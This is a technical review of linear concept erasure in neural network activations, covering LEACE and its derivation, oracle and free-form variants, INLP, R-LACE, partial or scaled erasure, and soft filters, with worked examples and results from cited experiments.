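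They then tested whether a steering edit should preserve an activation's norm, as some recent methods require. They rotated each activation until its cosine with a concept direction reached a target γ, and multiplied its norm by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They measured damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives their results for γ = 0.7, along with the distance an activation moves if it starts at right angles to the concept direction.

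| Norm multiplied by | Distance moved, relative to the original norm | Perplexity relative to the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 262.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 151.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 107.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 83.5 |

The edit that moved activations the farthest did the least damage. The norm had little effect on steering, which varied by about 2.5 percentage points across the four settings. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that strictly preserving the norm is not always the right constraint, and that an edit needs separate settings for angle and length.

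The evidence against preserving the norm is strongest for strong edits, which are the least useful because a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still broken. At γ = 0.3, perplexity was 1.71 times normal with the norm preserved and 1.69 times normal with the norm 20% larger. At γ = 0.1, preserving the norm was slightly better. Strict preservation therefore raises perplexity very little, if at all, for moderate edits. The best norm multiplier for strong edits was the largest one tested, so the optimum may be higher.

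They suggest that a longer activation has more room for the other information a token carries. This is hard to reconcile with how these models work, because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. A longer activation does reduce the relative effect of what later layers add to it, which may be a better explanation. They did not test either explanation.

Mahalanobis distance does not reliably rank edits by the damage they do either. In a further experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the edited activations by 0.2 radians while keeping their norm and their cosine with the concept direction fixed. Rotating them towards high-variance directions raised perplexity by 32% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for random directions, yet Mahalanobis distance would normally count the high-variance rotations as smaller. Each range comes from only two runs.

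All of these experiments concern steering. Erasing a single direction usually changes an activation's angle much more than its length. For example, if an activation's cosine with the erased direction is 0.3, an orthogonal projection through the origin turns it by 17.5° and shortens it by 4.6%. Erasing hundreds of directions can shorten it a great deal, in which case the change in norm is worth reporting separately.

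### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it holds fixed | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | The units of one layer in one model | To cap the move of each activation there |
| Mean squared distance | The units of one layer in one model | To compare erasers on the same activations |
| Share of variance | The overall scale, whatever the mean | To compare layers, or models of similar width |
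| Distance relative to the norm | The scale of each activation, including the mean | To cap edits when norms differ between tokens |
| Distance relative to the mean gap | The size of the concept's own signal | To check whether a limit is strict or loose |
| Mahalanobis distance | The variance along every direction | When coordinates have very different scales and rows far outnumber them |
| Dimensions removed | The number of directions, whatever their variance | To compare projections, together with a distance |
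| Angle and change in norm | Direction and length, separately | When the edited activations go back into the model |

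## The smallest edit that removes all linear information

LEACE is a formula for the smallest edit that completely prevents linear probes from detecting a concept. It works because a linear probe trained in the ordinary way can detect a concept only through differences between the class means.

### Why only the class means matter

Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label.

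Suppose both classes have the same mean, μ. Any linear probe with output wᵀx + b then has the same average output, wᵀμ + b, in both classes. A convex loss curves upwards, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average output (Jensen's inequality). The probe therefore does no better than predicting the constant wᵀμ + b for every input.

For the other direction, suppose that no linear probe beats the best constant guess. Logistic regression is one such probe, and its best constant guess assigns every input the probability p, the share of the data in class 1. Starting from that guess, with w = 0, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is

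E[(p − Z)x] = −Cov(x, Z).

If no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant predictor, Cov(x, Z) must be zero, because otherwise a small step in w along Cov(x, Z) would lower the loss. This covariance equals p(1 − p)δ, and p(1 − p) is positive whenever both classes occur, so the difference between the class means, δ, must also be zero.

With more than two classes, the argument uses one indicator variable for each class. The covariance of the activation with the indicator for class j is the share of the data in that class times the difference between the class mean and the overall mean.

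Any linear score computed from guarded activations therefore has the same average in every class. For instance, a linear score for "surgeon" cannot be lower on average for women than for men. This applies only to the score itself. A classifier with many classes usually turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear function, and Belrose and colleagues warn that a second classifier trained on those probabilities can recover some of the concept.

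### Deriving LEACE

An eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a matrix, changes the mean gap from δ to Pδ, so it guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix. They all delete the direction of δ, but they can differ in the subspace where the edited activations end up, and the choice of subspace determines the size of the edit.

Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because they move each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But the subspace need not be at right angles to δ, and a different one can allow a smaller edit. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the first coordinate and the label are independent, each +1 or −1 at random, and the second coordinate is their sum. Only the second coordinate covaries with the label. An orthogonal projection sets it to zero, which is a mean squared edit of 2. Replacing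 it with a copy of the first coordinate erases the label just as completely with a mean squared edit of only 1, because the copy preserves the part of the second coordinate that is independent of the label.

LEACE finds the best replacement of this kind for any data, in three steps:

1. Whiten: compute y = W(x − μ), where μ is the overall mean and W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Every coordinate of y has a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. The mean gap becomes Wδ.
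2. Project: remove the part of y that lies along Wδ with an orthogonal projection.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

No smaller edit works, which can be shown one coordinate at a time. Apart from its mean, each coordinate of the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, vᵀy. A linear eraser replaces it with another weighted sum, aᵀy. Since the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the mean squared change is ‖a − v‖². Guarding the concept requires a to be perpendicular to Wδ, and the closest such vector to v is its orthogonal projection, which the second step computes. The mean should stay unchanged, because shifting every activation by a constant c would add ‖c‖² to the size of the edit without erasing anything.

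For a binary concept, the three steps reduce to one line:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

LEACE moves every activation along δ, by a distance that depends on the activation's position along a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which linear regression would use to predict the label. With k classes, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 directions. If activations do not vary in some direction, Σ has no inverse, so a pseudoinverse replaces it and leaves that direction unchanged. The formula also works for a numerical concept such as age, but the guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error.

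### Why one eraser is smallest under every inner-product norm

An inner-product norm measures the squared size of an edit v as vᵀMv, where the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance are both examples. Computing vᵀMv is equivalent to squaring the movement along each of a set of perpendicular axes and adding the squares with fixed weights.

The argument above minimised the squared change in one coordinate at a time, and it works for the coordinate along any axis. LEACE therefore minimises the mean squared change along every axis simultaneously. Any choice of weights for the directions, such as their importance to later layers, gives the same formula.

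This result holds for the average squared distance, so it does not show that LEACE is the best eraser when there is a cap on how far any single activation may move.

### The size of the edit for a binary concept

Orthogonal projection, LEACE and an eraser that is allowed to see the label all move activations along δ. They can be written as

r(x) = x − sδ,

where s is a number that varies from one activation to the next and averages zero. The edit changes the mean gap from δ to (1 − g)δ, where g is the difference between the average values of s in the two classes. It erases the concept completely when g = 1, and its mean squared size is ‖δ‖² Var(s). Finding a small edit therefore means finding a quantity whose class averages differ by exactly 1 and which otherwise varies as little as possible.

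An orthogonal projection along δ uses s = δᵀ(x − μ)/‖δ‖², so its mean squared edit is

δᵀΣδ / ‖δ‖².

LEACE uses s = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which has a variance of 1/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Its edit is

‖δ‖² / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

An eraser that sees the label, called oracle LEACE, uses s = Z − p. The variance of a binary label is p(1 − p), so the edit is

p(1 − p)‖δ‖².

The LEACE formula is easier to interpret after splitting the covariance into the variation within classes, Σw, and the variation between them: Σ = Σw + p(1 − p)δδᵀ. Write D for δᵀΣw⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the class means relative to the spread within classes. The standard formula for inverting such a sum (Sherman–Morrison) gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = D / (1 + p(1 − p)D), and the LEACE edit becomes

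p(1 − p)‖δ‖² + ‖δ‖² / D.

The first term is the size of the oracle's edit. The second is the increase in size from not knowing the label, and it is small when the classes barely overlap. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) gives a special case consistent with this formula. It measures distance after whitening by the within-class covariance, so ‖δ‖² equals D, and gets 1 + p(1 − p)D.

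### A worked example

Take two equally common classes, with p = 1/2, and two coordinates. The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 9. Adding the variation between classes gives

Σ = [2 1; 1 10],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The last column of the table shows what happens to an activation at (1, 4) from the first class.

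| Eraser | s | Mean squared edit | (1, 4) moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ | 7.0 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| LEACE | 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ | 3.8 | (−0.3, 2.7) |
| Oracle LEACE | 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the label | 2.0 | (0, 3) |

All three edits move both class means to (0, 0), so no linear probe can detect the concept after any of them. The activation at (1, 4) has a high second coordinate mostly by chance, since that coordinate varies a lot within each class. The orthogonal projection treats this chance variation as part of the concept and moves the activation by 3.5. LEACE gives the noisy second coordinate a ninth of the weight it gives the first, and moves the activation by 1.8.

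LEACE's advantage over the orthogonal projection depends on the covariance of the data, Σ. The two are identical whenever δ is an eigenvector of Σ (a principal direction of the data), as it would be if both coordinates had the same variance within classes.

A smaller edit also does not necessarily preserve more information. In the example, both the orthogonal projection and LEACE preserve x₁ − x₂ and delete everything else. An invertible linear map turns one output into the other, so a linear probe refitted without regularisation would make the same predictions from either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about LEACE and SPLINCE, a variant designed to preserve information about a chosen task. The size of the edit matters for components that are not retrained after the edit, including the network's later layers, and for probes whose training penalises large weights.

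Unlike an orthogonal projection, the slanted projection can make an activation longer. LEACE moves the point (3, −3) in the example to (0.6, −5.4), which is 28% farther from the mean. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of language models in turn, activation norms at certain layers of some models grew without limit. They solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, just enough to stop the total variance from rising. The blend still removes all linear information about the concept, because both matrices send δ to zero, and its edit is no larger than the orthogonal projection's.

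LEACE also needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, while an orthogonal projection along δ does not. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted several erasers to simulated data in which every direction had the same variance within classes, so LEACE would have been identical to the orthogonal projection if the covariance had been known exactly. With 32 coordinates and only 32 pairs of labelled activations, LEACE had a median "linear cost" of 2.09, compared with 1 for the orthogonal projections. When labelled activations are scarce, the orthogonal projection may well be the better choice.

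### Using the label to make the edit smaller

Oracle LEACE, also derived by Belrose and colleagues, uses linear regression to predict each activation from its label, then subtracts the prediction while leaving the overall mean unchanged. EleutherAI showed in a blog post that, for a binary concept, this means adding (p − Z)δ to each activation, where Z is the label (0 or 1), p is the fraction of examples with Z = 1, and δ is the mean of class 1 minus the mean of class 0. If the classes are equally common, each moves half of the mean gap towards the other. No edit that equalises the class means can be smaller on average.

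The eraser can only edit activations whose labels are known. Interpretability researchers often have these labels, but someone running a classifier on new biographies usually does not.

Because the edit depends on the label, it can also leave information about the label in the activations. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that a coordinate is 1 for 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, and 0 otherwise. The best possible classifier then identifies the class from this coordinate 80% of the time. The class means differ by 0.6, so the oracle subtracts 0.3 from every value in class 1 and adds 0.3 to every value in class 0. Both classes now have a mean of 0.5, and the coordinate no longer helps logistic regression predict the class. But class 1 now contains only the values −0.3 and 0.7, and class 0 only 0.3 and 1.3, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the class every time.

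Real networks can exploit such traces. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI trained deep networks from scratch on data edited with oracle LEACE, and these networks often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* describes the same risk for its basic quadratic eraser, which applies a different map to each class. EleutherAI suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which cannot learn to use the traces. Ordinary LEACE computes its edit from the activation alone, so it cannot add information about the label.

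Free-form LEACE comes between the two. In a further post, EleutherAI derived the smallest edit that equalises the class means when r can be any function of the activation, linear or not, but cannot use the label. For a binary concept, it uses

s = p(1 − p)(f(x) − p) / Var(f(x)),

where f(x) is the probability that an activation x belongs to class 1. Its edit can't be larger than that of LEACE, since LEACE is one of the functions it could have chosen. It can't be smaller than the oracle's, since the oracle may use the activation and the label together. If the two classes in the worked example are normally distributed, numerical integration gives a mean squared edit of about 3.4, compared with 3.8 for LEACE and 2.0 for the oracle.

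Estimating f(x) is hard. LEACE needs only means and covariances, but free-form LEACE needs the right probability at every point of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. EleutherAI suggests training a neural network to estimate it if enough data is available. An imperfect estimate can still erase the linear information, because subtracting sδ equalises the class means for any s whose class averages differ by 1. Rescaling a rough estimate of f(x) can meet that condition, but the edit will be larger than with the exact f(x). In the worked example, even a perfect estimate would make the edit only a tenth smaller.

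### INLP and R-LACE

The earlier linear methods searched for directions to delete by training classifiers. INLP works as follows for a binary concept:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project every activation orthogonally onto the space perpendicular to w, so that this classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

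Each round deletes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the directions are perpendicular to each other, so all the rounds together make a single orthogonal projection. They also noted that gender might still be readable among nurses alone even when it is unreadable over the whole dataset. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

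INLP needs many rounds because it deletes the direction of the classifier's weights instead of δ, the difference between the class means. In the worked example with normally distributed classes, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, or (9, 1), because it relies mainly on the less noisy coordinate. Deleting that direction is an edit of only 2.3, but it leaves a mean gap of 1.77 out of the original 2.83. The accuracy of a refitted linear probe falls from 85% to 62%, which is still above the 50% expected by chance. A second round deletes the only direction left, bringing the edit to 12 and leaving every activation at the same point. LEACE finishes in one step because it moves each activation along δ, although it also uses Σ⁻¹δ to calculate how far.

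An orthogonal projection along δ also completes the erasure in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method, called Mean Projection, and compared it with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. Linear classifiers did about equally badly after either edit, but Mean Projection changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on WEAT, a test of stereotyped associations between words.

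R-LACE, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2022, searches for the projection directly. The user first chooses how many directions to delete, k. The method then sets up a contest in which a linear classifier tries to predict the concept while an orthogonal projection that deletes k directions tries to make the classifier's loss as high as possible. The set of such projections is awkward to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that contains all these averages. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to a fixed total, and its name is the Fantope. The search repeats three operations:

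1. Hold the matrix fixed and adjust the classifier slightly to lower its loss.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and adjust the matrix slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace the matrix with the nearest member of the Fantope.

At the end, the method rounds the matrix to a true projection. For linear regression, deleting the direction of the covariance between activation and label solves the contest exactly. For a binary concept, that direction is δ, so this is the same as Mean Projection.

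Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT's activations for the biographies. They first reduced the activations to 300 dimensions, then refitted the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender gave 53.5% accuracy.

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
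| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

One round of INLP barely affected gender accuracy, as the worked example suggests for classes this easy to separate. Profession accuracy fell by less than two points when R-LACE deleted 100 directions, but by more than seven with INLP, so the damage depends on more than the number of directions deleted.

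### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues ran LEACE, R-LACE and INLP on the same task, using BERT's last layer. For each edit they trained a new logistic regression to predict gender, and plotted its accuracy against the mean squared distance between original and edited activations, which ranged from roughly 2 to 6. Only LEACE brought gender accuracy down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it calculates the edit without training.

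The theory guarantees that no other linear eraser can match LEACE's erasure with a smaller edit on the data used for fitting, so the interesting result is how close R-LACE comes. The plot omits orthogonal projection along δ, so it cannot show how much of LEACE's advantage on BERT comes from whitening and how much from deleting the right direction. It also shows little about weaker erasures, which a scaled-down LEACE edit could provide.

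The LEACE edit lowered the profession classifier's accuracy by only two points and more than halved its gender gap. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

The remaining gap is consistent with the guarantee, because linear guardedness makes the average of any linear score the same for men and women across the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. This also helps explain how refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations could widen the gap again, even though no linear probe can predict gender across the whole dataset.

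### When nothing survives

Erasing a binary concept removes only one direction from the activations, even if every coordinate covaries with the concept. Erasing a concept that consists of many numbers can remove far more, because the eraser has to delete one direction for each independent way in which the activations covary with the concept. If there are as many of these directions as coordinates, the zero matrix is the only P that satisfies the condition, and LEACE returns the same constant for every input.

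Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) work through such a case in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. They study what medical models use from raw data, such as an image, beyond the features that a doctor would consider. In their example, the activation has four independent coordinates, and the concept to erase is a vector of four expert features. Each feature correlates with one coordinate, and the correlations are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3.

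LEACE deletes all four coordinates, although the expert features explain only 9% of the variance of the last two. This removes the entire variance of 3.03, so a larger edit would serve no purpose. Oracle LEACE, which for a numerical concept subtracts what the expert features predict, takes an edit of 2.49. A linear reader can then still recover 91% of the variance of each weakly correlated coordinate and 51% of the variance of the coordinate with a correlation of 0.7. To keep the weakly correlated directions intact, Tello Ayala and colleagues delete only the strongly correlated ones, so the erasure is incomplete.

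Sampling error makes this more likely in practice. Even if only a few directions truly covary with a many-valued concept, chance correlations in the data will make the others appear to covary with it, and exact LEACE deletes those too. The rank of the estimated covariance between activations and concept is the number of independent directions LEACE will delete, so it is worth checking before erasing such a concept. If the rank is close to d, LEACE will leave almost nothing behind.

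## Stopping short of complete erasure

LEACE removes the whole mean gap with an edit of fixed mean squared size C, which is 3.8 in the worked example. If the norm budget B is smaller than C, no affine eraser (one that applies a matrix and adds a constant) can make the class means equal, so some of the concept must remain. Scaling down the same edit shrinks the mean gap, but a linear probe refitted afterwards can still predict the concept as well as before.

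### How much of the mean gap a smaller budget removes

A scaled LEACE edit moves each activation a fraction λ of the way to its fully erased position:

x + λ(r(x) − x),

where r is the full LEACE eraser. The mean gap shrinks from δ to (1 − λ)δ. Every move is λ times its full length, so the mean squared edit is λ²C. A budget of B therefore removes the fraction

λ = √(B/C)

of the gap. A quarter of the squared budget removes half the gap, and 1% of it removes a tenth. The last tenth is expensive, because going from λ = 0.9 to λ = 1 takes 19% of C.

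An affine edit that shrinks the whole gap by the fraction λ must have a mean squared size of at least λ²C. Making each of its moves 1/λ times as long gives another affine edit, which removes the whole gap and has a mean squared size 1/λ² times as large. Belrose and colleagues proved that an affine edit that removes the whole gap has a mean squared size of at least C. Leaving a gap of the same length in a different direction doesn't allow a smaller edit, because the eraser would have to change δ by a longer vector.

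The same square law appears in research on fair prediction. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, studied models that predict a number for members of different groups. They measured unfairness as a squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions, and the size of the edit as the mean squared change to the best available predictions. The smallest edit that leaves a fraction α of the unfairness averages the original prediction with a completely fair one, giving the original a weight of √α. This edit is (1 − √α)² times the size of the edit needed for complete fairness, so halving the unfairness takes an edit less than 9% as large. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) also found that the best compromises lie on the direct path from each group's distribution to their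 common average.

By this measure, mild edits achieve a lot of erasure for their size. But the mean gap and this kind of unfairness are both distances, and bringing two classes closer together does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart.

### Why a refitted probe loses nothing

The full LEACE edit subtracts sδ from an activation x, where s is a number calculated from x. The scaled edit subtracts λsδ, which gives x′ = x − λsδ. Calculating s again from the edited activation gives s′ = (1 − λ)s, so for any λ below 1

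x = x′ + [λ/(1 − λ)] s′δ.

This formula restores the original activation exactly, so a linear probe refitted without restrictions recovers exactly what it did before the edit, as it would after any invertible affine edit. Its accuracy stays constant until λ = 1, where the formula divides by zero and the accuracy drops to chance. Above 1, the edit is invertible again, and the concept returns with its sign reversed.

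In the worked example, δ = (2, 2) and the variances within each class are 1 and 9. The table assumes that the classes are equally common and normally distributed, and that every reader's threshold is at the overall mean.

| λ | Mean squared edit | Length of mean gap | Refitted linear probe | Frozen reader along the mean gap | Frozen reader along the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.83 | 85.4% | 73.6% | 85.4% |
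| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 85.4% | 64.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 0.28 | 85.4% | 53.1% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 3.80 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 8.55 | 1.41, reversed | 85.4% | 35.6% | 14.6% |

The frozen reader along the mean gap adds the two coordinates. At λ = 0.5 the edit turns that sum into 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, which depends mostly on the noisier coordinate, so accuracy falls. For a reader along the best direction, (9, 1), the edit multiplies each score by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 every score is half as far from the threshold but still on the same side, so this reader's decisions don't change. If one class were much rarer, however, the best threshold would lie away from the overall mean, and shrinking the scores could put nearly all of them on one side of it.

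In a network's later layers, a scaled edit may likewise gradually weaken the use of a concept while leaving it fully available to a newly trained probe. Tuning λ with a frozen reader is risky for the same reason. At λ = 1.5, the reader along the mean gap is only 35.6% accurate, which could be mistaken for stronger erasure than the 50% at λ = 1, but a refitted probe is again 85.4% accurate.

### Better ways to spend a small budget

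Scaled LEACE minimises the mean gap for a given edit size, but it is not the affine edit that minimises leakage. An affine edit can reduce the accuracy of an unrestricted refitted probe only if it deletes a direction completely, which means removing all the variance along it. The edit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest variance along any direction in the data, which is 1.88 in the worked example.

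With a budget of 2.5, the eraser can replace (x₁, x₂) with (0, x₂ − x₁/2). The best refitted linear probe then has an accuracy of 56.5%. With the same budget, scaled LEACE has a λ of 0.81 and leaves the best refitted probe with an accuracy of 85.4%, even though its mean gap is about half as long (0.53 against 1). If someone may refit a probe and the budget is below C, deleting a slightly wrong direction is better than shrinking the right one. One round of INLP also deletes a slightly wrong direction.

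An edit can also depend on something other than the activation. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) considered the usual partial repair, which moves two groups with different distributions a fraction λ of the way to a common distribution. In one of their examples, the first group's values are spread evenly between K and K + 1 and the second's between −K − 1 and −K. The groups don't overlap until λ passes 2K/(2K + 1), so with K = 10, a 95% repair would still leave every person's group perfectly predictable.

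They proposed a random repair instead, which moves each data point all the way with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. No classifier can then tell the groups apart on the repaired points. The same idea works with LEACE in the worked example. Erasing a random quarter of the activations is an edit with mean squared size 0.95, and it cuts the best linear accuracy to 76.6%, while scaled LEACE with the same budget doesn't lower it at all. But three quarters of the people get no protection, and the mean gap falls by only a quarter rather than a half, because the fraction removed is B/C instead of √(B/C).

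If the labels are known, a scaled version of oracle LEACE does even better. It moves the two classes towards each other without shrinking the spread inside them, so they overlap more. With a budget of 0.95, it lowers the best linear accuracy to 62.8%. As with full oracle LEACE, using labels can leave traces that a nonlinear probe picks up, although it doesn't in this example.

### Why accuracy falls gradually in practice

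Measured accuracy rarely drops suddenly as the edit approaches complete erasure. One reason is that most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. In the worked example, the refitted probe's weights must be 1/(1 − λ) times as large as before, which is ten times at λ = 0.9 and a hundred times at λ = 0.99.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula for the effect of such a penalty in ridge regression, which fits a linear probe while adding κ times its squared weights to the error. With n rows of data, the weight on each principal direction is

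c / (v + κ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the label and v is its variance. Shrinking a direction by 1 − λ multiplies c by 1 − λ and v by (1 − λ)². The effect on the probe's predictions is the same as multiplying the penalty on that direction by 1/(1 − λ)², which is a hundredfold at λ = 0.9.

Noise after the edit has a similar effect. If rounding or a random process in a later layer disturbs the edited activation, the formula that restores the original activation also magnifies the disturbance. The next table gives the accuracy of refitted linear probes in the worked example. The ridge probe has κ/n = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate.

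| λ | No penalty or noise | Ridge penalty | Noise after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.4% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.9 | 85.4% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| 0.99 | 85.4% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

With an extremely large penalty, a ridge probe's weights line up with the covariance between activation and label, which for two classes is the direction of the mean gap. Its accuracy at λ = 0.5 would be 64.4%, the same as for the frozen reader along that gap. The strength of the penalty can therefore change the apparent strength of a partial erasure by 21 points, so a leakage figure for a partial edit means little unless the penalty is reported too. An auditor who wants the worst case should rescale the edited activations, then refit the probe with several penalties, including a very weak one.

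A stronger penalty can sometimes be more informative, however. Emneby and colleagues trained probes to predict people's years of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations for their names, using 8,000 names and 4,096 coordinates. They then swapped the part of the activation along each probe's direction between pairs of people, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. The probe without a penalty fitted the years best, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. With a ridge probe chosen for its performance on this test, the error was 7.1. They attribute this to the probe without a penalty putting large weights on directions with little variance, where even a small chance covariance has a large effect. A scaled edit reduces the variance along the concept's own direction, so a probe without a penalty may find information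 there that the rest of the network barely uses.

When an eraser is fitted on few rows, the curve flattens near λ = 1, because accuracy on new rows stays above chance even there. When λ is below 1, a least-squares probe without a penalty makes the same predictions from the edited rows as from the originals, however few rows there are, so a shortage of data gives no protection against it.

Finally, many concepts occupy several directions, and erasers often remove them one at a time. Each deletion lowers probe accuracy a little, so a series of them looks like a gradual decline. Suppose a concept has four equally common classes, formed by two independent yes-or-no attributes that each need half of C to erase. Deleting one attribute completely uses half the squared budget and cuts a perfect probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%. If both deletions are instead scaled down to fit that same half, accuracy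 stays at 100%.

The number of deleted directions therefore controls the strength of the erasure. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, changing the rank of the projection traded erasure against the usefulness of what remained, and strong erasure often required deleting a large subspace. Even after 20 rounds of INLP on part of speech in BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that a refitted classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

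### Soft filters and deletions in language models

Researchers used soft filters for erasure well before anyone tested them with refitted probes on language models. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) applied one to word vectors. A conceptor is a matrix that describes the directions in which a chosen set of vectors varies most, and its complement shrinks those directions without deleting them. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) proposed a partial projection that corrects some words less, to spare long vectors that happen to have a component along the bias direction.

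*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* compared a soft filter with real deletions. Its filter multiplies a direction of variance v by

1 / (1 + α²v),

where α, the aperture, sets the strength. The multiplier is never zero at a finite aperture, so the filter is invertible.

The experiment covered three language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion) and seven traits, such as sycophancy, hallucination and humour. Each combination of model and trait had 200 activations, half from answers written under an instruction to show the trait and half from answers to the same 20 questions under the opposite instruction. The researchers fitted each eraser on 120 activations, trained a new weight-penalised logistic probe on another 40, and tested it on the last 40, whose questions did not appear in the other two sets. They rotated these roles five times and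 plotted the probe's balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) against the size of the edit as a share of the total variance. The table gives averages over all 21 combinations.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Share of variance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.893 |
| Soft filter | 0 | 0.1% | 0.893 |
| LEACE | 1 | 7.9% | 0.663 |
| INLP | 1 | 7.9% | 0.829 |
| INLP | 4 | 16.9% | 0.758 |
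| INLP | 20 | 55.1% | 0.669 |
| Random projection | 1 | 2.1% | 0.893 |
| Random projection | 20 | 43.9% | 0.891 |

Deleting 20 random directions was an edit more than five times as large as LEACE's, but it barely affected the probe. One round of INLP made an edit almost exactly the same size as LEACE's but lowered probe accuracy less than a third as much. INLP took 20 rounds to reach about the same accuracy as LEACE, with a mean squared edit seven times as large. Under INLP, accuracy fell a little with each increase in rank, as expected when an eraser removes a concept one direction at a time.

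LEACE's figure stayed well above 0.5, most likely because there was so little data. The models' activations have between 1,536 and 4,096 coordinates, which is 13 to 34 times the number of rows used to fit the eraser. When instructions were held out instead of questions, LEACE's figure was 0.651 and the methods ranked in the same order.

The soft filter's result is consistent with the invertibility argument but is a weak test of it. At the aperture used, 0.05, the filter shortened no direction by more than 17%, and its edit amounted to a thousandth of the variance. The random projection that deleted one direction was a larger edit and also had no effect. At an aperture of 2, the filter would shrink the highest-variance direction in the strongest case to 0.3% of its length. In theory, an unrestricted probe would still recover everything at that setting, while a probe with a weight penalty might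 fail. Refitting probes there would have been a better test, but the researchers refitted them only at 0.05.

### Attenuating values by how specific they are to the concept

The partial edits described so far apply the same strength to every value along a direction. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) vary the strength with the value of each coordinate, so that values typical of the concept shrink most. They edit either the model's activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is meant to stand for a single concept.

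Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), works on one coordinate at a time:

1. Estimate how often the coordinate takes each value under each concept, from labelled data.
2. For a new value x, calculate π(x), the probability that it came from the target concept, treating all the concepts as equally common beforehand.
3. If x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the coordinate's mean under the target concept, multiply it by 1 − π(x). Otherwise leave it alone, because the estimates are unreliable where data is sparse.

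Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 4 under the target concept and 0 under the only other one. A value of 4 almost certainly came from the target, so APP reduces it to about 0.001. A value of 3 becomes 0.05. A value of 2 is equally likely under both concepts and becomes 1, while a value of 1 is outside the window and doesn't change. Inputs of 1 and 2 now give the same output, so unlike scaled LEACE, this edit can destroy information. The window also leaves a value of 7 unchanged, even though it is stronger evidence of the target than a value of 4.

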